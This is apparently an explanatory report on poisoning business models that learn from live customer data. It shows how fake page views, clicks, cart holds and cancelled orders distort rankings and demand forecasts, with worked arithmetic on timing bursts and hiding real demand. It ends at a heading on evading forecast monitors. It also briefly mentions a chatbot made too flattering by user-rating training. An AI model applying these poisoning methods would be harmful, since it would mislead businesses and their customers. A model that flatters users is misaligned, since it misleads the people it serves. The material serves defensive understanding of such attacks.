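# Data poisoning by fake customers in systems that learn from live interactions, and what filtering can prevent

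## How a business's models learn from its customers

Online shops, marketplaces and apps record what their customers do, and many train models on these records. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to data. Such models estimate how much of a product will sell, choose what each visitor sees and sort honest content from spam. They keep learning as new records come in, so anyone who can create records can influence them. Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by putting chosen examples into its training data. An attacker may be able to do this with fake customers, without breaking into any computer.

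Here, an event is one recorded customer action: a page view, click, cart addition, order, return, vote or report. A fake customer is an account or session, run by software or hired people, whose actions are meant to mislead and don't reflect real demand. Fake customers are coordinated when one party directs many of them towards the same effect, so that each can look ordinary.

### One purchase through the loop

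Suppose a customer searches a shop for a rain jacket, opens a product page, puts the jacket in the cart and pays. If the shop uses Google's search and recommendation service for retailers, code on its pages can send each step to Google as a separate event. Google Cloud's *About user events* lists seven kinds of event, from a homepage view to a completed purchase. The core of each record is the kind of event, a visitor identifier, the product and the time.

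The event then counts towards the figures that managers read on a dashboard, such as revenue per user and the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase). It also becomes training data, and the service treats searches, product views, cart additions and purchases as signs of popularity. A false purchase therefore inflates both the dashboard figures and the training data, so a manager who checks a surprising recommendation against the sales chart may find that the two agree.

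Training then shifts the parameters so that the model predicts slightly more interest in the jacket. In response, the shop moves the jacket up the search results or orders another box for the warehouse. The higher ranking lets more visitors see the jacket and click on it, while the products it displaced lose views. Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions* describes an example in which visitors with no history first see the most popular products, which gives those products still more exposure. Each new round of data therefore reflects both what customers want and what the shop showed them because of the model's predictions.

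A model may have little data about a single product. Google Cloud requires 250,000 searches over 90 days across the whole shop before it will tune search results to shoppers' behaviour, but it requires an average of only ten page views per product from searches over 30 days. A few dozen extra views would barely change the shop's totals, but they would outnumber the existing views of a product that had only ten.

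Businesses use these events in four main ways. The simplest is sales analytics, which doesn't require a model. Software adds up the events, and people use the totals to set prices and advertising budgets.

Demand forecasting turns past events into stock orders. Amazon forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day so that it can place stock near the people who will want it. Its earlier systems relied on sales history, and its newer model adds information such as weather patterns and holiday schedules. According to Amazon's job advertisement *Data Scientist, Demand Forecasting*, these models influence automated inventory decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars every week.

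The third use is ranking and recommendation, as in the jacket example. The last is training on customer feedback. A classifier, which is a model that assigns things to categories such as spam or fraud, can be trained on customers' votes, reports and payments as evidence of the right answer. Companies now train language models on similar feedback. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal, and it later listed this among the changes that may have made the model too flattering. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and the system handles over 400 million requests a day.

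### From weekly retraining to updates after every event

The traditional way to keep a model current is batch retraining, which means collecting data for a while and then training again. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, does this in its recommendation service, Personalize. According to AWS's *Maintaining recommendation relevance*, the service retrains its standard recommenders every seven days, building entirely new models from all the data in the client's datasets. Its list of trending items refreshes every two hours, and with some settings AWS adapts a visitor's own recommendations as events come in. Forged clicks could therefore reach the trending list within hours, but the main model only at its next weekly retraining.

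Online learning means updating a model from data as it arrives, after each event or in frequent batches. Cursor produces a new version of its programming agent every five hours from real users' sessions. Large recommenders can update much faster. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, describe production systems that train continuously on interactions. The bottleneck is copying updates to the machines that serve customers, since sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model takes more than 26 minutes over a standard fast network. The researchers, one of whom works at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, move part of the training onto the serving machines and cut the delay to under a second. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) reports even faster updates on a smaller scale, with a new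 rating affecting what the recommender serves within 2.5 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

Businesses pay for fast updates because stale models lose money. In recorded traffic from ByteDance, Yu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one. They cite industry studies which found that a 0.1% loss of accuracy can cost millions in revenue and that delays of more than five minutes measurably reduce users' engagement.

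A small piece of arithmetic shows what faster updating changes. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use the estimation of an average as their simplest example of online learning. Leaving out the safeguards they add, the rule is:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new value

The learning rate η sets how much weight the newest value gets. If a product normally sells 20 units a day and η is 0.1, one day of 60 sales, 40 of them fake, raises the online estimate to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24, and a second such day raises it to 27.6. A plain average over the last 100 days would have risen only to 20.4 after the first day. When the fake sales stop, the online estimate's error shrinks by a tenth each day, so the estimate recovers by itself. A smaller η would reduce the effect of the attack, but the estimate would also respond more slowly to a real rise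 in demand.

Fast updating also leaves less time for checks. An event filter is a rule or model that decides, as an event arrives, whether it comes from a fake customer. Quarantine keeps new data out of training until checks have passed or outcomes are known. A reference set is a fixed, curated set of examples on which a retrained model must do well before release. A shop that retrains weekly has days to use all three, but one that updates after every event has only the filter unless it deliberately delays the data. It also depends on a learning rule that limits how far any few events can move the model.

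### Poisoning, evasion and accidental pollution

The standard definitions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It places poisoning in the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model's parameters, which fake customers cannot change directly. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, but does not change the model itself.

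A fraudster who disguises an order to get it past a fraud detector, and succeeds, has evaded the detector. If the fraudster first places and pays for hundreds of small orders so that the next version of the detector learns to classify such orders as normal, that is poisoning. In a system that learns from live data, an event that gets past the filter enters the log as genuine and becomes a training example, so evading the filter is often the first step in poisoning the model trained on that log.

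Some false data comes from sources with no hostile purpose, such as search-engine crawlers, price-comparison tools and a company's own test scripts, which also load pages and generate events. Google Cloud tells retailers to keep synthetic and duplicate events out of their uploads because they lower model quality and often prevent training from succeeding. The damage can resemble an attack, but nobody chose these events for their effect on the model, and a harmless crawler does not change its behavior when a filter starts to catch it.

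### What attackers want, know and can do

Attackers have different goals. One seller wants to promote a product, another wants to push down a rival's, and a saboteur may just want the forecasts or recommendations to be bad. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability attacks, which in the case of poisoning degrade a model's overall performance, from integrity attacks, which make it produce the outputs the attacker wants. Research on recommenders draws a similar line, and *Spattack* (2025) calls targeted attacks typically stealthier and more harmful in practice. That seems right for a shop, because routine monitoring picks up a general collapse in accuracy, while one misplaced product barely changes average accuracy.

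Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses only the interfaces open to ordinary users. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. Papers do not apply these labels consistently. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its attacker black-box because the recommender's design is hidden, but it also gives the attacker part of the training data, or similar public data, to build a substitute model. By NIST's definitions, that is closer to gray-box. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) uses the label gray-box for a comparable attacker, who builds a substitute for the target model and injects fake users before the platform retrains.

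An attack that succeeds only with full knowledge may be weak evidence of what a dishonest seller could do, and *Spattack* criticises earlier attacks on recommenders for assuming access to most or all of the interaction history. But a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands a less informed one with the same powers.

The size of an attack is F, the number of fake customers or corrupted rounds in the period under study. Some papers use C instead. Mao and colleagues count fake accounts as a share of all users, so on a platform with a million users, 1% means 10,000 accounts and 0.05% means 500. Bose and colleagues instead fix the probability that any given data point is poisoned. These measures are not interchangeable, because a single account can produce one event or thousands.

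The last difference is whether attackers can only add events or can also alter records. The NIST definition covers both, but fake customers can only add sales or clicks, not delete real ones. Suppose a shop ranks two jackets by purchases, and one leads the other by 100 to 80. Someone with access to the database could reassign 11 purchases to put the trailing jacket ahead, 91 to 89. Fake customers would have to buy it 21 times. Hurting a rival is harder still when the model uses only totals, because the rival's real sales stay in the log. It is easier when the model uses ratios. If 5 of 100 visitors who see a product click on it, 100 fake visitors who see it without clicking will halve its click rate from 5% to 2.5%.

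A static attacker prepares all the false data before training begins, whereas the dynamic attacker that Bose and colleagues study watches the model change and chooses each new fake accordingly. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) distinguish two attackers by their goals when a model updates after every example. The semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the data stream, like a seller who wants the top spot on the morning of a big sale. The fully-online attacker tries to maximise the total damage across every version of the model, like a seller who wants the top spot all month.

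Both of these attackers are stronger than any fake customer. They know the whole stream in advance, including what honest customers will do later, and can alter a limited number of examples anywhere in it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) redefines both attackers so that they can only add examples. The semi-online attacker still sees the whole stream and can insert fakes anywhere. The fully-online attacker sees only the past, can add examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and tries to raise the model's total error on the genuine examples. Of the four attackers, it is the most like a group of fake customers, although it still knows the learning algorithm and the filter.

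### Recall, drift and regret

An event filter's recall is the share of fake events it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine events it wrongly rejects. If 500 of 10,000 events are fake, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 450 fakes, misses 50 and rejects 95 genuine events. If only 50 of the 10,000 were fake, the same filter would catch 45 fakes and reject about 100 genuine events, so most of the events it rejected would be genuine.

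Drift is a change over time in the data, whether from real customers or from an attack. AWS's *Amazon Personalize enhances automatic solution training* (2024) presents automatic retraining as a remedy and suggests training more often in peak seasons. But a retrained model learns a false trend as readily as a real one. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, operators of industrial plants retrain attack detectors to keep up with normal sensor drift, which gives an attacker the chance to feed in false readings.

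Regret is how much less reward a learning algorithm earns over a whole period than the best fixed choice would have earned. Suppose a shop can show each of 1,000 visitors one of two banners. If showing everyone the better banner would have brought 50 sales, an algorithm that tries both and ends with 44 has a regret of 6. The fully-online attacker described by Wang and colleagues tries to raise the model's total error, which is closely related to regret but doesn't subtract the errors that even the best fixed model would have made.

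## What fake customers can forge, what it costs and what has been seen

Many of the attackers in the research described above can put any example into a model's training data, but fake customers can only do what a business lets its customers or their software do. Each action also costs them something. A false page view is almost free, while a false order takes money, a delivery address and often an account. The table lists six kinds of event from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are rough estimates based on what each action requires, and they differ from shop to shop.

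| Event | What the business records | Decisions that use it | Cost in money | Accounts and traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit sent straight to an analytics service | An event in the analytics reports, with no matching visit in the website's own logs | Advertising budgets, website changes | Almost nothing | No shop account; the shop sees little of the sender |
| Page view | Page or product, time, visitor identifier, rough location | Traffic totals, conversion rates, popularity rankings | Almost nothing, or a little more through home internet connections | Usually no account; leaves a network address, which may belong to someone else |
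| Click | The item chosen and the list or search in which it appeared | Search rankings, recommendations, tests of page designs | Slightly more than a page view | Usually no account; leaves a trail of earlier steps |
| Cart addition that holds stock | Product, quantity and time; available stock falls | Availability, popularity rankings | No purchase price, but holds may need renewing | Often no account; leaves repeated holds without purchases |
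| Order later cancelled or returned | A sale, then a cancellation or refund | Forecasts, restocking, rankings | Money tied up until the refund, and sometimes delivery fees | Contact details, usually a payment method and an address |
| Paid order that stands | A completed sale | Forecasts, restocking, rankings, revenue figures | The price, minus whatever flows back to the forger | The same, with a lasting payment record |

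A forger can choose the event that moves the model most per dollar. Suppose a ranking model counts one purchase as much as 50 page views. If a false purchase costs $11 and a false view costs a hundredth of a cent, 50 false views have the same effect as the purchase for half a cent. Giving purchases more weight therefore helps less than it seems to, unless the weight of a view is close to zero. But shops have a good reason to train on views and clicks, because most visits don't end in a purchase. Without them, a model would have very little data on new or slow-selling products.

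### Hits and page views

Google Analytics, which websites use to measure their traffic, normally gets its data from code on the website's pages. A business can also send events directly to Google's servers through the Measurement Protocol. A shop might use it to report kiosk purchases or offline sales. Forgers can use it to send false events, and Search Engine Land's *Spam traffic in GA4* lists this abuse as one source of them.

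This kind of forgery is old. *Spam Filter Segment* (Zaccaro, 2017), a guide for web analysts at George Mason University, separates bots that visit a website from "ghost traffic", which goes directly to the analytics service. Ghost traffic never reaches the website, so blocking rules there can't stop it. Sending events directly has limits, however. Google reserves some event names for its automatic collection, and a business that sends events only through the protocol may get only partial reports. Ghost traffic also doesn't enter the shop's own records of orders and stock. It misleads people who read the analytics reports, but it reaches a model only if the business trains one on that data.

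To forge an ordinary page view, software has to load the page, which leaves a network address that may reveal little. Some bots send their requests through home internet connections, according to *Grinch Bots strike again*, a 2024 account of holiday bot traffic by Cloudflare, which runs a large web network. These bots look like customers shopping from home, and they can keep switching addresses. A shop that traces such a visit may find only a household that had nothing to do with it.

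### Clicks and skewed metrics

A click usually gives a model more information than a page view because it shows which product a visitor chose from a list. Clicks are only slightly harder to forge, since the software has to load the list and then select something. Software can also lower rival products' click rates by loading lists without clicking, as the 100 fake visitors did in the earlier example.

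The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, calls this kind of manipulation skewing. Its *OAT-016 Skewing* defines it as repeated clicks, page requests or form submissions "intended to alter some metric". The metric may be public, such as likes, poll results, reviews or a price that changes with demand, or hidden, such as the performance figures that a company's managers use. OWASP treats false clicks on advertisements as a separate threat, ad fraud.

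OWASP's definition of skewing includes intent, so a harmless crawler that inflates a visitor count doesn't qualify. The entry doesn't mention trained models. If only a manager reads the altered figure, it can mislead only that person, who may doubt it because they know about a recent campaign or a broken page. But when a model trains on the same events, the forger has poisoned its data, and the model can repeat the error for every visitor who sees its rankings.

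### Carts that hold stock

Some shops reserve an item when a customer puts it in a cart, so fake customers can take their products off sale without buying anything. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* defines this attack as using up the stock of goods or services without ever completing the purchase. It differs from scalping, in which the attacker buys the goods, usually to resell them, and from denial of service, in which the attacker exhausts the website's computing resources.

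Suppose a shop has 30 rain jackets in stock and holds each one added to a cart. Ten fake customers who each add three jackets will stop everyone else from buying one. The shop records ten cart additions and no sales. A model that treats cart additions as interest will rate the jacket as popular, while the jacket's recorded sales fall because real customers can't buy it. If each hold lasts 15 minutes, each fake customer must fill a cart 96 times to block sales for a whole day. This still costs almost no money, but it leaves a pattern that few real customers would produce. In a shop that sets stock aside only at payment, the same cart additions would block nobody and would only make interest in the jacket look higher.

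The method works wherever a business lets people reserve something before they pay. OWASP's examples include hotel rooms, restaurant tables, flight seats, and products that customers reserve online, then collect and pay for in a shop. OWASP also includes things that aren't for sale, such as places in a queue or shares of a budget.

Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies and sells them bot protection, describes scalpers who check a shop repeatedly until a product becomes available and then fill carts with it. The shop then lists the product as out of stock, so search engines may send customers to other retailers and rank the shop lower. If the scalpers go on to pay, they are no longer denying inventory in OWASP's sense and their orders are real sales, although orders that seem to come from many customers may come from one reseller.

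### Orders that come back and orders that stand

An order is a stronger sign of demand than a cart addition, and it's harder to fake in large numbers. One account that buys the same jacket 21 times will stand out, so a forger needs many accounts with believable payment methods and addresses. An investigator can use those details to look for links between the accounts.

Paid orders are a fairly cheap way for sellers to promote their own products, because they get most of the money back, but an expensive way to make someone else overstock. In the earlier example, fake customers had to buy the trailing jacket 21 times to put it ahead. Suppose the jacket costs $40, the marketplace keeps 15% of the price and delivery costs $5. A seller who secretly buys their own jackets gets the jackets back and loses $6 in commission and $5 in delivery on each, or $231 in total. An outsider would have to spend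 at least $840, but could resell the jackets.

Returns reduce the outsider's cost to some fees and the temporary use of $840. They also remove the false sales from the shop's final figures, but perhaps too late. If customers have two weeks to return a jacket and the shop retrains its model every week, the model will learn from the false sales at least once before the returns arrive. The next model trained from scratch can recover if the shop subtracts returns from past sales, but the false demand stays in the data if the shop counts every order as a sign of interest.

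Cancelled orders can be cheaper still, especially where the business doesn't charge until it ships the product or provides the service. The business may have set aside stock or sent a worker before the order is cancelled.

### How much traffic comes from bots

Several companies now report that bots generate around half of web traffic. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites Cloudflare's figure of 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 and a figure of 53% from Thales, a French technology group. Cloudflare says bots overtook humans in June 2026, while Thales says it happened in 2023. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that there is no standard measure because no single provider sees the whole web. Each company counts the traffic it can observe, and its customers may not be typical. Both companies sell protection against bots,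 so they benefit when website owners worry about these numbers.

Only some of these bots are hostile. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) classes 40% of all internet traffic as bad bots, which leaves 13% for harmless ones such as search crawlers. For retail, Toneguzzi (2026), in *How Cybercriminals Are Targeting Retailers’ Automated Systems Ahead of Black Friday*, cites the same Thales research as finding that bad bots make up 41% of observed traffic. This may be a mix-up, because Thales' own key findings give 41% as the share of bot attacks that pose as the Chrome browser. The match could also be a coincidence, since the retail figure is close to the 40% that Thales reports for the internet as a whole.

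According to Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), AI bots made up 47.9% of commerce traffic on its network as of December 2025. This is higher than Thales' figure for bad bots, but the two can't be compared directly because an AI bot may be harmless. Some are shopping agents, which act for real customers and may place real orders.

Bot traffic can also come from people who badly want a product and have no intention of misleading anyone. *Scarcity in DDR5 RAM Fueled by AI Demand Sparks Massive Scalping Surge* (2026), by the bot-protection company DataDome, examined traffic to shops selling computer memory in early 2026, when demand from AI data centers had made it scarce. It found that scalping bots visited pages for DDR5, a current type of memory, six times as often as legitimate visitors did. One operation made over 10 million requests and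 checked particular products every 6.5 seconds. Digital Citizen's *RAM Scalper Bots Reportedly Make Up 91% of Traffic* (2026) reports that bots made 91% of visits to memory listings at one retailer over two weeks. BGR's headline, *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic*, applied the figure more broadly, to a retailer's whole site.

The memory bots were easy to recognise once someone looked. Tom's Hardware reports that they visited only memory listings and never used the search box or the cart. Their traffic didn't fall at weekends or rise in the early evening, as human traffic does. A shop that ranked products by page views would have greatly overestimated how many people were interested in memory, but the bots wouldn't have affected a ranking based on cart additions. They were looking for stock to resell, so they polluted the data without trying to poison it.

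These percentages don't measure the share of false events in a model's training data. A bot can load a page without triggering the code that records an event, and analytics services remove some bots before they compile their reports. Google's *Known bot-traffic exclusion* says that Google Analytics automatically excludes bots on an industry list and others that Google has identified. Website owners can't turn this off or see how much traffic it removed. The share of false events in a shop's data may therefore be much lower than 40%, though it may be much higher for a single product.

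### The wave from Lanzhou and Singapore

In mid-September 2025, according to the marketing agency Octiv Digital, websites began to receive a wave of visits that Google's filter didn't remove. Google Analytics placed most of them in Singapore and Lanzhou, China. Stan Ventures, another marketing agency, reports in *GA4 Flooded With Bot Traffic From China And Singapore* that such visits made up 30% to 60% of the total on many affected sites. One site owner in Portugal reported a rise of 15,000% in three days. The visits typically consisted of the start of a session and one page view, with no scrolling, clicks or purchases.

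The wave also reached websites that have little to do with shopping. Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (2026) reports that the two cities accounted for a fifth of traffic to US government websites over three months. It also cites WIRED magazine's reporting that many people suspected companies of collecting text to train AI models. Nobody has confirmed this, and Octiv Digital's finding that the visits were often missing from websites' own server logs counts against it. If the bots never contacted a site, they can't have copied its text, and the hits would be a new case of ghost traffic. But many sites use an intermediary that stores copies of their pages, and a bot that loads a stored copy may also leave no entry in the site's log.

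The false visits could distort business decisions even if they produce no clicks or purchases. A shop with 1,000 real visits and 30 purchases has a conversion rate of 3%. If false visits then make up 60% of the total, the shop records 2,500 visits and the rate falls to 1.2%, although real customers are behaving as before. A manager might blame a new page design or cancel a successful advertisement. Search Engine Land's list of the effects of such spam includes traffic totals that hide a real decline and broken comparisons between page designs.

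Google's public response has been limited. Stan Ventures writes that Google confirmed the problem, but it quotes Raúl Revuelta, a Product Expert on Google's help forum. Google gives that title to experienced volunteers, so the quotation isn't a company statement. In its release notes, Google (2026) announced a filter in June that lets owners exclude events by hostname, the website name recorded in the event. In September it added an option to accept only approved hostnames, because owners had to keep updating their filters for "new sources of spam". The notes don't mention Lanzhou or Singapore. The list of approved hostnames also doesn't apply to events sent through the Measurement Protocol, so businesses have to check those events another way.

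Google warns that these filters apply only to new events, so a business that trains a model on earlier traffic will still include the false visits unless it removes them itself. Stricter filtering can also mislabel real visitors. Statcounter (2026), a competing analytics service, introduced stronger bot detection after a rise in fake visits, and several users replied that it had labelled real visitors, including themselves, as bots. These complaints don't establish an error rate, but they show how stricter filtering can lead to an undercount of real visitors.

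The purpose of the wave remains unknown. Someone trying to corrupt shops' demand forecasts would have had little reason to visit government websites, and visits without cart additions or orders would have been a weak way to corrupt them. The evidence supports calling the wave widespread pollution of analytics data, but not a poisoning attack.

### Has anyone poisoned a stock plan?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately using bots to poison a model that plans stock. The closest commercial example is cart holding. Toneguzzi reports that Thales' researchers saw bots add products to carts without buying them, which created artificial scarcity during product launches and sales. Thales says that attackers target retailers' automated stock systems because they can resell the goods at a large profit. These attackers interfere with stock deliberately, but they want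 the goods or the scarcity itself, and any change to the retailer's next forecast would be a side effect.

People have created false demand without bots. In January 2014, employees of the ride company Uber in New York ordered more than 100 rides from its competitor Gett and then cancelled them. The false orders used up drivers' time, much as a full cart uses up stock. Uber said its staff had wanted to recruit Gett's drivers, and it expressed regret over the tactic. Nothing in that explanation suggests an attempt to change how Gett predicted demand.

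In June 2020, TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music registered for Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, without intending to go. The campaign announced more than a million ticket requests and prepared an outdoor stage for people who wouldn't fit into the arena. The city's fire department counted about 6,200 people inside, and the campaign cancelled the outdoor speeches. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to false demand changing a capacity plan, but the cause is uncertain. The campaign said it had removed false registrations from its estimates, and it blamed protesters and media coverage for the low turnout. People made the plan, and nobody has shown that a trained model was involved.

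The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A shop that orders too many jackets because of fake customers ends up with unsold jackets, just as it would after an ordinary forecasting mistake. If it discovers the cause, it has little reason to tell its competitors. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to show that particular events were fake, that someone created them to mislead the shop, and that a forecast retrained without them would have led the shop to order a different amount.

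## How false demand moves a forecast and a stock order

A shop that buys stock before its customers arrive has to forecast demand to decide how much to order. Fake customers can push the forecast up by placing orders they don't intend to keep. They can also push it down by keeping real customers' demand out of the records. Hiding demand can do more damage, because a low forecast leads the shop to buy less stock, and if it sells out the next day, its records miss even more demand.

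### From daily orders to the next purchase

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe exponential smoothing as a standard method in business forecasting. Its simplest version is the online average described earlier, with a smoothing weight α in place of the learning rate η. With α = 0.2, the latest day's demand makes up a fifth of the next forecast, and its weight then shrinks by a fifth each day. Other versions add a trend or a seasonal pattern.

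A forecast of average demand doesn't settle how much to order, because demand varies and running short rarely costs the same as having stock left over. The standard model for this choice is the newsvendor problem, whose name comes from a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost as:

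cost = c_o × units left over + c_u × units short

Here c_o is the cost of each unit left over and c_u is the cost of each unit short. One more unit in the order saves c_u if demand turns out to exceed the order, and wastes c_o if it doesn't. On average, extra units therefore pay for themselves until the order covers demand with probability:

q = c_u / (c_o + c_u)

This number is the critical ratio. Suppose an online grocer buys fresh loaves for $1, sells them for $5 and throws away unsold loaves each evening. Each loaf it is short costs $4 in lost profit and each leftover loaf costs $1, so q is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the order that covers demand on 80% of days is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117. Averaged over many days, the grocer then has about 19 loaves left over and is about two short per day.

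### Ten fakes a day or a hundred at once

Now suppose fake customers order ten loaves a day and cancel before delivery. The grocer's forecast counts every order when it comes in, including orders the grocer can't fill, so it receives an average of 110 a day. Starting from 100 and with α = 0.2, the average forecast is:

forecast after n days = 110 − 10 × 0.8ⁿ

The forecast reaches 102 after one day of false demand and 108.9 after ten, and it can never pass 110. The stock order rises from 117 to about 126 after ten days, and to about 127 if the false demand continues.

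Ordering 126 loaves costs the grocer only about $2.40 a day more on balance. On an average day, about 27 loaves are left over, up from 19, but the shortage falls from two loaves to one. The loss grows faster than the number of fake orders. In the long run, ten fake orders a day cost about $3 a day, while fifty cost about $39, because the grocer already has enough bread for almost every real customer and nearly all the extra loaves go to waste. A shop selling rain jackets would lose less at first, since it can sell a leftover jacket the next day and order fewer.

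If the same 100 fake orders all arrive on one day, the forecast jumps by 20, and the excess then shrinks by a fifth each day.

| Forecast after day | Ten fakes a day for ten days | 100 fakes on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 120.0 |
| 2 | 103.6 | 116.0 |
| 5 | 106.7 | 108.2 |
| 10 | 108.9 | 102.7 |
| 15 | 102.9 | 100.9 |
| 20 | 101.0 | 100.3 |

The total excess over time is the same in both columns. A single fake order adds 0.2 to the next forecast, 0.16 to the one after, and so on, for a total of 1. A smaller α lowers the peak but makes the excess last longer, so the total stays the same.

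The attacker can choose when the excess arrives. A burst just before an important order distorts that order most, and Petropoulos and colleagues report that anomalies right where a forecast begins affect it most. This would suit an attack on a product that a shop orders once a season. But a burst is easy to notice, because a day with 200 orders is five standard deviations above the average, while a day with 110 is only half a standard deviation above it.

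A burst can also increase later orders by raising the estimated standard deviation. If the grocer estimates it from the last 30 days, one day with 100 fake orders raises it from 20 to about 27. That adds about six loaves to each order until the day drops out of the estimate. A rule that caps or ignores extreme days would remove most of this effect, but it would do little about ten fake orders a day, because 110 orders is an ordinary day for this grocer.

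### Sell-outs that hide real demand

So far the grocer has seen every order, but many shops record only sales, and a shop can't sell more than it has available:

recorded sales = the smaller of demand and available stock

When a product sells out, the shop learns only that demand was at least as high as sales. Statisticians call this censoring. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. and records 100 sales, although customers wanted 200. A forecast based on those 100 sales will be too low, and the next order may cause another sell-out.

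Fake customers can cause this by holding stock in carts. Suppose the grocer has 117 loaves and fake customers keep 40 of them in carts all day. Ignoring daily variation, real customers buy the other 77. A system that treats sales as demand then forecasts 0.2 × 77 + 0.8 × 100, or about 95, and orders 112 loaves. The next day the fake customers hold 40 again, which leaves only 72 to sell. The forecast keeps falling by almost five loaves a day, and after ten days it is about 54, although 100 people a day still want bread. The 40 unsold loaves each evening should make a person suspicious, but an automated system could treat them as further evidence of over-ordering.

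Ordinary sell-outs can start the same spiral. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily orders in which each forecast set the stock and the stock limited the next day's recorded sales. With standard exponential smoothing, the stock level kept deteriorating once sell-outs began. They add that the simulation is unrealistic in that any real manager would step in. A manager probably would step in during a collapse, but people don't reliably improve forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where managers' adjustments reduced the accuracy of the statistical forecast from 65% to 62%.

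Data that Wang and colleagues collected from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer, show how large the ordinary bias can be. They cover 863 perishable products in 898 stores, with hourly stock levels. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the morning restocking, but 26% were by 8 p.m. One forecasting model trained on raw sales underestimated demand by 7.4% overall and by 11.5% for fast-selling products. When the researchers estimated the missing demand and trained on the repaired data, the best method reduced the overall bias to 0.6%. For slow-selling products, though, most repairs made the forecasts too high. The researchers could test forecasts only in periods without sell-outs, because nobody can observe what customers would have bought if a sold-out product had been in stock.

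### Why the usual corrections need an honest stock record

The classic correction for sell-outs is the Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics. Kumar and Mouchtaki illustrate it with five observations, which, multiplied by 100, represent days with sales of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The product sold out on the days with sales of 30 and 70. Each day starts with a weight of one fifth. The sell-out at 30 shows only that demand was at least 30, so the method divides that day's weight equally among the three days with higher sales, which now weigh 4/15 each. It then moves all the weight of the sell-out at 70 to the day with sales of 90, which ends up with 8/15. If the critical ratio is one half, a shop that treats sales as demand orders 50 units, while a shop that uses the correction orders 90.

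The correction works only if the shop knows on which days it sold out. Suppose fake carts caused the sell-out at 70 while the warehouse system still listed 20 more units. The shop would record an ordinary day with a demand of 70, and the corrected order would fall from 90 to 70. Pedregal and Trapero use a different correction, a Tobit model, which treats sales at the stock limit as a lower bound on demand. It performed well in their simulations, but it also assumes the limit is known. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) warn in *The Data Debt of Stockouts* that a shop must check that its recorded stock is the real limit on sales before relying on it. A shop worried about fake carts would therefore need to record how many units customers could buy, which may be fewer than the warehouse holds.

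Some data include no stock record. For a benchmark built from grocery transactions, *InvEvolve* (2026) flags a day as possibly censored if sales are zero or unusually low for the level expected from nearby days. It then adds an estimate of the missing demand. This might correct a sudden drop caused by fake carts. But if the fake customers held a few more units each week, the expected level would probably fall too, and the affected days might no longer look unusual.

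More data of the same kind may not help. Chen and colleagues give the example of a product for which daily demand is either zero or one. The records show no demand on 20% of days and a demand of one on another 20%. On the remaining 60%, the shelf was empty. Depending on what customers wanted on those days, the true share of days without demand could plausibly be 25% or 75%. With the costs in the example, the shop should place an order if the share is 25% but not if it is 75%. Both shares fit the records perfectly, so collecting ten times as many such days would not help the shop decide.

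In this research, the hidden days may differ from the others because managers stock more when they expect to be busy. An attacker could create a similar difference by holding carts only on the busiest days.

A few days with plenty of stock can greatly improve a shop's orders. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) finds that a shop can learn the best order from past sales only if its past stock exceeded that order. Kumar and Mouchtaki considered a shop with 100 days of observations, a critical ratio of 0.8 and stock for only 70% of the highest possible demand. Replacing one of those days with a fully stocked day reduced the worst-case extra cost of the Kaplan–Meier order by about 20%, and replacing five cut it to a third. Such days are therefore a good way out of a downward spiral. They would also be an attractive target, since distorting one would probably affect the forecast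 more than distorting an ordinary day.

### Naveiro's attacks on a monitored forecast

A careful business would monitor its forecasts for sudden changes. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, asked whether an attacker could change a business decision without setting off such a monitor.

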